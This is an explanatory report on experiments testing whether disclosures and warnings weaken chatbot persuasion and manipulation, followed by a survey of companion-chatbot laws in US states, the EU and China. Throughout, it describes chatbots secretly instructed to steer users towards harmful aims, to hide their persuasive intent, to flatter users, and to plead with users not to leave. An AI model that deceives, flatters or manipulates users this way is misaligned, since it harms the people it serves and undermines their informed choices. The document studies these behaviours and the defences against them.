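In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the effect of disclosing a chatbot's intent. Each of the 1,500 participants spent two to six rounds discussing one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. The researchers presented the chatbot, which ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as outreach from a campaign. It had no information about which disclosure a person had seen, so it couldn't adapt its arguments.

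The control group saw only the chat window. A second group first saw a card labelled "AI-generated" that described their partner as "an AI chatbot, not a person", and a banner repeated this during the chat. A third group saw the same card with a highlighted box that began, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The box named the policy the chatbot would promote and disclosed the chatbot's instructions not to admit that it was trying to persuade. Below the box, the card quoted part of the instructions and stated that the chatbot would use facts, evidence and expert opinions. This group's banner repeated that the chatbot was instructed to change their opinion. The second and third groups had to stay on the card's page for at least ten seconds.

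Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points out of 100 with the AI label alone, 12.6 points in the control group and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. After adjustment for people's starting opinions, the control group and the AI-label group differed by only 0.06 points (90% confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08). Participants could hardly have learned anything new from the AI label, because when the researchers asked afterwards whom they had been talking to, 98% to 99% of every group, including the group with no label, chose "AI chatbot". The experiment is therefore a good test of reminding people that they are talking to an AI, but not of telling people who believe they are talking to a human.

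The intent disclosure gave people new information, and they responded roughly as persuasion-knowledge theory predicts. Compared with the AI-label group, they rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale and reported arguing against the chatbot more in their heads. They also felt five points colder towards it on a 100-point scale, but not clearly angrier. Some argued back in the chat, where 15.5% of them used at least one phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of the control group and 7.5% of the AI-label group.

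People who saw the intent disclosure did not protect themselves by leaving early. They sent slightly more messages than the control group, 3.4 compared with 3.0, and so read more of the chatbot's arguments. About 79% of them remembered the disclosure afterwards. If the disclosure worked only on people who remembered it, it reduced the chatbot's influence on them by about 8.6 points, or roughly two thirds.

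This chatbot had instructions to build "a logical case rather than using emotional appeals", so the result doesn't show that disclosure would weaken a guilt trip or flattery. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of its claims as accurate, using a method that earlier researchers had compared with professional fact-checkers' judgements. On the hidden-influence account, the chatbot was still manipulative because it concealed its purpose, but it also gave people reasons they could weigh.

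This makes it harder to say how much influence a good disclosure should remove. An accurate new fact about a policy can be a good reason to change one's mind, whoever supplies it. Some of the remaining 6.3 points may be reasonable learning, and some of the reduction may come from people dismissing good evidence because of its source. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note the drawback for governments and others who might use chatbots to inform the public.

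The researchers disclosed the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal the aim at once, so they can't tell which mattered. Learning that a chatbot is hiding something might put people on guard even if they would tolerate open campaigning. The researchers also chose policies on which a chatbot had already proved persuasive. They estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policies, but their statistical method pulls the estimate for each policy towards the average, which makes the results look more uniform. And because participants had to complete two rounds, the experiment can't show how many people would refuse to talk to such a chatbot.

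### Marking tactics during the conversation

Smith and colleagues built an interface called DISARM to identify which messages serve a chatbot's overall aim, which disclosing the aim alone doesn't do. They tested it with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice.

The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had secret instructions to steer each person towards a harmful aim. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority. It had to vary its approach and back off when the user resisted, partly because testers of an earlier version had often noticed the manipulation.

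Of the participants, 250 used an ordinary chat window and 238 used DISARM, which worked as follows:

1. The chatbot's first three replies appeared without any marking.
2. A notice then appeared in the middle of the screen. It warned that the chatbot could be manipulative, named the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social), and tagged any earlier replies that had used a tactic.
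3. A short tutorial explained the interface.
4. For the rest of the conversation, a small tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure.
5. A user who wanted to know more could press "Scan". DISARM then highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might affect her, and described the hidden aim it might serve.
6. A summary modelled on a nutrition label showed how many replies had used tactics, which tactics and aims were involved, and what a healthier assistant would have done. Users could open it at any time, and it appeared again at the end.

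DISARM mainly discloses tactics, but it also gives a general warning about behaviour and reveals possible aims. Smith and colleagues tested these together, so they don't know which part protected people or whether the notice alone would have been enough.

Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The statements included "Overworking can lead to better outcomes" and "Companies generally act in users' best interests." Beliefs shifted towards the chatbot's aim by an average of 15.3 points in the ordinary chat and 3.3 points with DISARM. Dividing the difference by the original shift gives the reduction that the researchers report:

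(15.3 − 3.3) / 15.3 = 12.0 / 15.3 ≈ 78%

The effect size was 0.50, twice that of the intent disclosure in the policy experiment. After adjustment for topic, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups was 7.9 to 16.3 points. The chatbot had shifted views by 15.3 points, so the difference could be anywhere from about half of its influence to all of it.

The 78% figure is also inexact because the system offered participants topics on which they had given low ratings for belief and confidence. People who give an unusually low rating, partly by chance, tend to give a higher one next time even if nothing has influenced them. This would raise both averages equally, leaving the 12-point difference intact but changing the percentage. If it accounted for two points of each shift, for example, the real reduction would be 12.0 out of 13.3, or 90%. A group that talked to a neutral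 chatbot would have shown how much ratings rise anyway.

DISARM may not have protected everyone. Its users shifted by 3.3 points on average, but individual shifts varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 23 points. If the shifts followed a bell curve, around 30% of DISARM users moved at least as far towards the chatbot's aim as the average person without DISARM. Some of them may have changed their ratings for unrelated reasons.

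DISARM also lowered people's opinion of the chatbot far more than the banners about flattery had. People rated their agreement that it had good intentions at 3.5 on a seven-point scale with DISARM and 5.0 without it. Their intention to act on at least some of its advice fell less, from 4.2 to 3.2. With or without DISARM, people's confidence in their belief ratings rose by about 11 points out of 100 after the conversation.

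The researchers sorted all 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent and found no pushback in 40.5% of them, though this includes messages sent before the first notice. Users disputed the substance of the advice in 28.4% of messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. People who pushed back less tended to shift further towards the chatbot's aim. This doesn't show that pushing back protects people, because those who already disagreed had more reason to push back.

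### Why did the notices have such different effects?

The table compares the strongest disclosures in the three experiments.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the notice revealed | A tendency to flatter, and its harms | The chatbot's aim and instructions | Tactics and possible hidden aims |
| How specific it was | The same for every conversation | Named the policy at issue | Marked particular phrases |
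| When people saw it | In a banner throughout the chat | On a card before the chat and in a banner throughout | From the third reply onwards |
| How the chatbot influenced people | By taking their side | With mostly accurate facts | With flattery and other manipulative tactics |
| Main measure of influence | Feeling in the right, willingness to repair | Support for a policy | Belief in a statement |
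| Effect on that influence | Not clearly different from zero | Reduced by about half | Reduced by 78% |

The more specific notices produced the larger reductions, which suggests that people need to know how a warning applies to their own conversation. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) provides evidence that this is not the full explanation. In two experiments with 3,208 participants, warnings reduced the effects of AI persuasion by 48%. General warnings alone reduced them by 46%, with a confidence interval of 33% to 58%. General warnings can evidently reduce the effects of some kinds of persuasion about as much as the detailed card did in the policy experiment, although the two were never compared directly.

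DISARM's tags appeared next to the manipulative messages, when users could still act on them. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of interfaces that defend users against manipulative design in AI conversations, offers some support for this approach, since people warned at the relevant moment complied with the manipulation less often than people who received no warning. But timing can't explain why the banner about flattery failed, because the banner was on screen during every message.

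At the end of the DISARM experiment, the researchers told all participants that the chatbot had used manipulative tactics, and revealed its hidden aim. People who had used the ordinary chat then rated their intention to act on its advice at 3.6, down from 4.2 but still above the 3.2 that DISARM users had reported before this explanation. A late disclosure may therefore undo less influence than an early one. But people may also have wanted to stay consistent with the answers they had just given, and the researchers didn't ask them to rate their beliefs again.

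The experiments differed in how easily people could ignore the disclosure. The policy experiment made people stay on the card for ten seconds, and DISARM interrupted them with a notice and a tutorial. People in the flattery experiment could skip their banner, and the paper doesn't report how many remembered it. If only half of them read it, its average effects would be roughly half as large as its effects on the people who read it. Repeating the experiment with a card that people had to read could test whether inattention weakened the effects.

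**The kind of influence.** Someone who learns that a campaign is behind a chatbot can easily dismiss its arguments. Flattery about a quarrel is harder to dismiss, because she then has to consider that she might owe someone an apology, and she may simply want to believe the flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that misinformation concerns the outside world, while flattery concerns a person's view of herself.

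The political experiments give this explanation some support. Warnings reduced the influence of chatbots that tried to persuade people about politics, but Marvel and Ju found that warnings did not reduce the overconfidence caused by flattery in political discussions. Because both findings concern politics, the difference may depend on whether a chatbot argues with people or agrees with them, though this is an inference from separate studies that measured different outcomes.

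Disclosure may help against emotional influence as well as against arguments. DISARM reduced the influence of a chatbot whose tactics included emotional pressure and flattery. However, the researchers report no separate results for emotional tactics, and most of the statements were about matters such as companies and overwork, not the user's own behaviour. The chatbot's advice was also designed to be harmful, so people may have found good reasons to reject it once they looked more closely.

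An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same notices to people talking with a chatbot that flatters them or one that tries to persuade them with arguments. If a specific, hard-to-miss warning worked against arguments but not against flattery, the kind of influence would be the likelier explanation. If it worked against both, the banner in the flattery experiment was probably too general or too easy to ignore.

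### Did people only report being less influenced?

Participants can often guess what researchers hope to find, and some adjust their answers to fit. Psychologists call this experimental demand. A card saying that a chatbot has instructions to change your opinion makes a study's purpose fairly obvious, and participants who don't want to seem gullible might move their second rating back towards their first. DISARM made the purpose even plainer by counting the manipulative messages.

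Demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think are expected, could also explain part of the result on flattery. Rating a chatbot lower after reading a warning about it is easy, but admitting to having wronged someone is uncomfortable, so these participants might do only the first.

There is some evidence that the effects go beyond what people report to researchers. In the policy experiment, people who saw the intent disclosure disagreed with the chatbot more often during the conversation, before they gave their final ratings. They could have been acting sceptical for the study, but many would have had to do so unprompted. In *AI Watchdog*, people who received timely warnings complied less than the control group but did not report noticing more manipulation. Someone trying to please the researchers would probably have claimed to notice it. But the study had only about 150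 participants in five groups, so it could have missed a real increase in awareness.

Researchers could reduce the problem by measuring what people do instead of what they report. For example, they could pay participants, have a chatbot try to persuade them to donate some of the money, and compare donations with and without a disclosure. They could also ask about the same beliefs weeks later in a survey that appears unrelated. For companion chatbots, they could measure how long users stay after saying goodbye. In the farewell experiments, people who perceived manipulative intent were less inclined to stay out of curiosity, but researchers have not yet tested whether DISARM's tags would help people leave.

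### Can software detect manipulation?

The researchers had the manipulating chatbot write a plan before each reply, in which it chose at most one tactic and one hidden aim. DISARM's labels showed what the plan contained. This let them test the labels' effect without also testing whether software could detect manipulation by reading the conversation, but a user of an ordinary chatbot would have no such plan to consult.

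Smith and colleagues also tried to detect tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and a language model labelled the same ones. The researchers compared the labels using kappa (κ), a measure of agreement that allows for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two people agreed with each other at 0.35 to 0.49, but the model agreed with them at only 0.01 to 0.11. If two labellers would agree on half of the replies by chance, the people's scores would mean agreeing on about 68% to 74% of replies. The model's would mean about 51% to 55%, which is too close to chance for its labels to be of much use.

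This was a small pilot of one classifier, and better ones may be possible. But the modest agreement between the two people points to a more basic difficulty, which is that developers need correctly labelled examples to train and test a detector, and people who study manipulation often disagree about which messages are manipulative. A single reply may not contain enough information to decide. "You've obviously thought hard about this" could be flattery or a fair comment, depending on what the user wrote and what the chatbot's operator wants.

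The chatbot's plan is also an imperfect record of the tactics in its replies. It might plan to use guilt but write a reply without it, or flatter the user without having planned to. In early interviews with 12 people, nobody rejected a tag outright, and several found the tags matched what they had already sensed. This suggests the tags were plausible, but people who have just read a warning about emotional pressure may see it more readily.

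A detector's warnings would also be less reliable in everyday use, where most replies are harmless. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 replies are manipulative, and that a detector catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 40 manipulative replies and 95 harmless ones, so about 70% of its warnings would be false alarms. In an experiment where half of the replies were manipulative, only about 11% of the same detector's warnings would be false alarms.

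### Who would provide an honest disclosure?

An operator that gives its chatbot a list of manipulative tactics could easily display each one as the chatbot uses it, but would have little reason to. An honest operator that found such tactics in its chatbot's plans could simply prevent them. Smith and colleagues suggest using a chatbot's internal plans to stop manipulative replies before they reach the user. They also want chatbots to respond to users' resistance, for example by dropping the hidden aim or presenting other points of view. Where an operator can take such steps, they would protect people better than a label would.

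The operator could also disclose the chatbot's instructions, as the card in the policy experiment did. The researchers knew the card was accurate because they wrote both it and the instructions. In a real campaign, only an independent audit could establish that the disclosure was accurate.

The maker of independent software, such as a browser extension, would have no interest in hiding an operator's tactics. However, the software could usually read only the conversation, so it would have to rely on a detector like the one that failed in the DISARM pilot. Users would also have to trust the maker with their most private chats.

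A warning about flattery is easier to provide, because researchers don't need to see a model's instructions or plans to measure how often it flatters people. A regulator could then require a warning based on the results. But this kind of warning had the least effect on people's judgement.

### Repeated warnings and general distrust

Each of the three experiments covered a single conversation, so they can't show how soon people would start to ignore the notices, as computer users do with security warnings. Smith and colleagues tried to limit this by interrupting users only once and making the details optional. Their first design showed a detailed list of tactics beside the chat, but early testers found it overwhelming and rarely used it. A regular user of a companion chatbot might still see hundreds of tags a week, and nobody knows how long the tags would remain effective.

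An effective warning could also keep someone in a harmful conversation, because an interface that points out manipulation may reassure users that it is safe to continue. Smith and colleagues call this risk a "protective honeypot". Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment can't show whether the tags would have encouraged people to leave or to stay. The researchers recommend that interfaces offer a clear way out, such as starting a new conversation or consulting a source other than AI.

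Warnings about one chatbot may also make people distrust others. DISARM users became less likely to agree that AI assistants generally have their users' best interests in mind, with their average rating falling from 4.6 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Ratings barely changed among people who used the ordinary chat. Both groups became less willing to act on an AI assistant's advice without checking it. The researchers measured these attitudes after telling everyone about the manipulation, so that explanation probably caused part of the decline.

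Some extra caution may be healthy, since people do not always know which chatbots have hidden aims. But a warning that makes people reject good advice along with bad does some harm, especially to someone who relies on a chatbot for accurate health information. To measure that harm, researchers would need to give some participants DISARM with an honest chatbot, including a few false alarms, and see whether they still accepted its good advice.

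## What must companies tell users by law, and what has it changed?

Laws on companion chatbots mostly require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI. They don't require operators to label a chatbot's manipulative tactics, and few operators would do so voluntarily. In experiments with people who knew they were using a chatbot, identity disclosure did not detectably weaken the effect of flattery or political arguments. The newest laws also restrict what a chatbot may write, especially to children.

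### New York and California

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. California's law, SB 243, followed on 1 January 2026, according to *AI chatbots face rising legal and legislative scrutiny* (2026).

| | New York's companion law | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots it covers | Systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering past sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue | Systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions |
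| What adults must be told | That they aren't communicating with a human, at the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours | That the chatbot isn't human, but only if a reasonable person would be misled |
| What children must be told | The same as adults | If the operator knows the user is a minor: that the chatbot is AI, with a reminder of this and a suggestion to take a break at least every three hours |
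| Who can sue | The state attorney general | Anyone injured by a violation |
| What the operator may have to pay | Up to $15,000 a day | The person's actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |

The definition in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* exempts any system that a company primarily designs and markets for efficiency, research or technical help. A company could therefore argue that the law doesn't cover its general-purpose assistant, even if some people use the assistant as a friend.

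New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) sets out the notice in a single sentence. It doesn't require a statement that the companion can't feel human emotion, although Higley's interview with Campos-Castillo describes one. It also doesn't define when one interaction ends and the next begins, as Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* points out. Suppose someone chats with her companion for 50 minutes, five times a day. The operator must give her one notice a day if each chat is a separate interaction, but two if the chats form a single interaction lasting more than four hours.

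*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* also requires a companion to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. *Section 1703* (2025) directs any penalties into a suicide prevention fund. An operator that ignored the rules for a year would risk up to about $5.5 million in penalties.

The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis written shortly before SB 243 passed, describes the bill as a response to the "emotional manipulation risks" of companion chatbots. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires notices, a published suicide protocol, a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and measures to keep sexual material away from children, but it contains no rule against guilt trips, flattery or pleas to stay.

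An app that openly advertises AI characters may not have to notify most adults, since a reasonable person would know the characters aren't human. This "reasonable person" test does little to protect someone with dementia who believes a character is a real woman when most people would not.

### What twelve states require

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws of this kind, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Only those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

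All twelve laws require companies to disclose that the user is communicating with an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. They differ in how often the disclosure must appear and in which products they cover. Most cover only chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship with the user. But the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska apply to any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which could include general-purpose assistants.

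Washington's law goes furthest on identity because it requires companies to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Several other states apply this rule only to minors. The Meta chatbot that assured a 76-year-old man he was talking to a real woman would have broken Washington's rule, regardless of any labels on the screen.

Every state except New York and Rhode Island gave minors extra protection. Typically, companies must take "reasonable measures" to block sexual content, avoid prolonging use with rewards such as points, and prevent emotional manipulation and dependence. Connecticut's stricter law bars a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Under most of the laws, these duties apply only if the company knows or has reason to know that a user is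 a minor, but Colorado and Georgia require some companies to estimate users' ages.

Tobey and colleagues describe these limits on manipulation as protecting minors. An adult whose companion chatbot pleads with her to stay is entitled mainly to be told that it is an AI. Tobey and colleagues list no duty for operators to disclose what they have instructed the chatbot to achieve, although this kind of disclosure halved a chatbot's influence in the policy experiment.

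### One farewell under two articles of EU law

The EU's AI Act deals with disclosure and manipulation in separate articles. Article 50, the disclosure article, began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed only some of its obligations, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026).

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that providers must design a chatbot so that people are clearly told they are interacting with an AI, no later than the first interaction, unless this is already obvious. The duty falls on whichever company offers the chatbot in the EU under its own name, so the company behind a companion app can't leave it to the developer of the underlying model. The fine for a breach is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover,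 according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

The European Commission lists "manipulation at scale" among the risks that Article 50 is meant to reduce. But the article covers only what people are told about the source of a message. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans some forms of manipulation, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

Suppose a companion app shows every new user the notice "This chatbot is AI, not human." One evening a user says goodnight, and her companion replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The app has met its duty under Article 50, which doesn't regulate what the chatbot writes after the notice. To apply the main ban in Article 5, a regulator would have to establish that:

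1. the plea was a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique
2. its aim or effect was to distort her behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision
3. it led her to a decision she would not otherwise have made
4. this caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

In the farewell experiments, this line kept people talking longer than a neutral goodbye did, which is some evidence on the third point. But staying online for another minute is not significant harm. The harm might be significant if the same line kept a 15-year-old awake until 3 a.m. on most school nights, or if the user had been about to phone a doctor.

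The word "purposefully" creates another difficulty. Under the Act's preamble, a company need not have intended to cause harm. But if a plea is a by-product of training on users' ratings, it isn't obvious that anyone used a manipulative technique on purpose. Instructions in a system prompt for the character to be jealous and codependent, which the leaked text for xAI's Ani reportedly included, would be much better evidence of purpose.

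Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This could help the 15-year-old. It is less clear that it would help a lonely adult, because loneliness is not one of the listed vulnerabilities.

### China's rules

China restricts emotional manipulation of adults more directly. Its rules on human-like AI services, which five government agencies published on 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The rules cover services built for sustained emotional interaction, but not customer service, workplace, education or research tools (CADE, *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction*).

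Just Security, an American law and policy site, summarises the main provisions. Companies must tell every user directly that they are talking to an AI, and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Companies may not use emotional manipulation to push users towards decisions against their own interests, or cater to users "excessively" in ways that cause dependence or damage real relationships. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other human-like services.

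As described, the rules would let a Chinese regulator act against a guilt-inducing farewell without first proving significant harm. The companion's message "you'd drop me over ten pounds?" would be a plausible target, since it pressed a woman who was short of money to keep paying. The rule against excessive catering seems aimed at flattery. It leaves officials to decide how much agreement is excessive and gives companies little guidance.

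### New York's second law

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies must keep from minors. A notice that the chatbot is an AI does not make these features legal.

The table shows the six features closest to emotional manipulation. The first three messages come from research described earlier, and the others are invented.

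| Restricted feature | A message that might break the rule |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or feels human emotions | "I feel lonely when you're not around." |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | "We were just starting to get to know each other!" |
| Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals | "Please don't leave, I need you!" |
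| Flattery or sycophancy | "You were completely right, and she owes you an apology." |
| Raising the user's emotions without being asked | "You seem sad tonight. Is it your parents again?" |
| Using personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago | "You told me last week that nobody at school talks to you." |

The other six cover deception about whether the chatbot is sentient, further companionship features that the attorney general may add, promotion of self-harm or drug abuse, encouragement of secrecy or isolation, engagement that overrides safety guardrails, and sexual content.

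The list might not cover the most effective farewell in the experiments, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." This message doesn't appeal to the user's feelings or flatter them, and the rule on engagement applies only where engagement overrides safety guardrails. A court might decide that "I want to say" suggests a human speaker, but the hook would still work if reworded as "There's one more thing you should know."

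The law covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, so it can apply to general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. An operator that breaks it faces penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and the attorney general can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law doesn't define whether a violation is one message, one user or one feature. If each message counts, 200 messages pleading with users to stay could cost an operator $5 million, nearly as much as a full year of violations under New York's first law.

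Supporters of S9051B cite cases in which children were harmed. In her memo, the bill's sponsor, state senator Kristen Gonzalez, describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users put them aside, so that the users feel guilty and stay online. Brinsa (2026) reports this in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, along with a statement by Adam Raine's parents that his death "did not need to happen." Gioino (2026) reports in *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'* that Hochul also pointed to "tragic incidents that should have been stopped."

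The state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, helped develop the bill, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. The state Assembly passed it unanimously in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country", Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

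Many children could be affected. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 72% had tried an AI companion, and 52% used one at least a few times a month (cited in Popular AI, 2026, *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*). The survey did not measure harm.

Supporters can also cite the experiments on labels and warnings. If a warning doesn't weaken the effect of flattery, a rule that stops the flattery may protect a child better. But those experiments tested adults, and nobody has yet shown that companies can reliably remove flattery without making chatbots less useful.

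### Age checks, vagueness and speech

S9051B protects minors, but it will affect adults too, because an operator may offer the restricted features only to users it has determined, by an approved method, are not minors. Not asking about age is no defence. A user's own declaration is enough to establish that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult. Until the state has detailed rules in force, operators must offer at least two methods of checking age, one of which must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. The operator must delete the information it collects unless another law requires it to keep that information.

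These limits reduce the privacy risk but don't remove it, because adults will still have to go through a check by a product they may confide in a great deal. Some may accept the restricted version instead.

The Business Council, a business lobby group, complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the age checks in an earlier version of the bill contradicted its "actual knowledge" standard. The final law still defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows is under 18, but it also requires an age check before anyone can use the restricted features. In practice, the default for everyone is therefore a version without those features.

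Companies also object that they can't tell what the law forbids. The law doesn't define "flattery", and Popular AI notes that an earlier draft restricted only flattery that took priority over a user's safety. Without that condition, "That's a smart question" might be illegal. Brinsa reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, in which a child confides in a chatbot and it replies that it is proud of her for doing so. A regulator might call that flattery, but it may also be the encouragement a frightened child needs. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Forum, told Levy that the law leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

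A regulator and a company could often disagree about whether a particular reply is manipulative, as the DISARM researchers did. The risk for companies is greater because the law covers features that produce a restricted output "at any point" in an interaction, so one unexpected compliment might bring a feature under the law. Regulations could solve part of this problem, for instance by giving examples of permitted praise.

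**Memory.** The rule on old information could sometimes make a chatbot less safe. In another of the Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The law may prevent the chatbot from using her earlier message to warn her. An exception for safety warnings would fix this without allowing a companion chatbot to bring up a child's loneliness when she tries to end the chat.

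S9051B could also weaken New York's first law, which defines a companion partly by its unprompted questions about emotions. S9051B lists those questions as unsafe for minors. A company that removed them for everyone could argue that its product was no longer a companion under the first law. That law might then no longer require the company to give users three-hour notices or have a suicide protocol.

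Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that the law could force companies to restrict tutoring and coding tools, and that its vague wording raises free speech concerns under the First Amendment. The concern about tools is realistic because the law exempts chatbots for research or technical assistance only if they can't respond on other topics. A tutor that can also chat about football would not qualify. Under the First Amendment, American courts usually examine a law most strictly when it restricts speech because of its content, and a ban on opinions and flattery appears to do that. A requirement to disclose that a chatbot is an AI is generally easier to defend. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

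California's second law, SB 1119, which the governor signed in September 2026, is less prescriptive. According to Brinsa, it generally requires companies to take reasonable measures against harmful behaviour. They must also assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. A company can therefore show that it followed a sensible process even if its chatbot occasionally behaves harmfully. This is fairer to careful companies, but it does less for a child who receives a harmful message than New York's rule does.

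### Have the laws changed anything?

Checking whether companies obey these laws is easier than checking whether the laws protect anyone. To test compliance with New York's notice rule, an investigator could open an account, chat for more than three hours and record what appeared on the screen. A search in December 2026 found no audits of this kind, only lawyers' summaries of the rules. Companies or regulators may have done audits without publishing them.

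Even a perfect result would show only that the notices appeared. A company can also comply in a way that defeats the purpose. California requires a clear reminder to take a break, but has no rule against making "Keep chatting" the most prominent button, as in one version of ChatGPT's reminder.

The largest recent action by states relied on older laws. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. Levy reports that the states sued under consumer-protection law. Three of the eight have passed laws on AI companions, but none was yet in force. The alleged conduct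 is closer to what research on sycophancy describes than to anything covered by a notice rule, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

OpenAI replied that it already had parental controls, break reminders and protections for different ages, and it had launched ChatGPT for Teens in August. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025. Both companies also faced lawsuits and bad publicity, so it's unclear from the timing alone how much the new laws contributed to these product changes.

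California will require operators to report each year, starting on 1 July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they use. A rise in referrals could mean more users in distress, better detection, more users overall or more false alarms. The reports won't cover users' attachment, time spent in the app or chatbots' pleas for users to stay. An earlier version of the law, SB 243, would have made companies count how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide and submit to independent audits, according to a California Legislature analysis.

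The staggered dates give researchers a chance to measure more. They could repeat the farewell audit from accounts in New York and Pennsylvania, which is not among the twelve states, just before and just after 1 January 2027. None of the accounts would have passed an age check. The effect of S9051B would be roughly

(New York after − New York before) − (Pennsylvania after − Pennsylvania before)

If the share of goodbyes that got a manipulative reply fell from 40% to 10% in New York and from 40% to 30% in Pennsylvania, the estimated effect of New York's law would be a reduction of 20 percentage points. Subtracting Pennsylvania's change removes the effect of model updates that reached both states. But if a company changed its chatbot everywhere because of the law, the comparison would miss that part of the law's effect.

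Such an audit would measure what chatbots write. To find out whether children were better off, researchers would also need to follow real users in both states and compare their sleep, loneliness and dependence. They would have to include children who moved to apps with weaker safeguards or got around the age check, because an audit of apps that follow the law would miss them.
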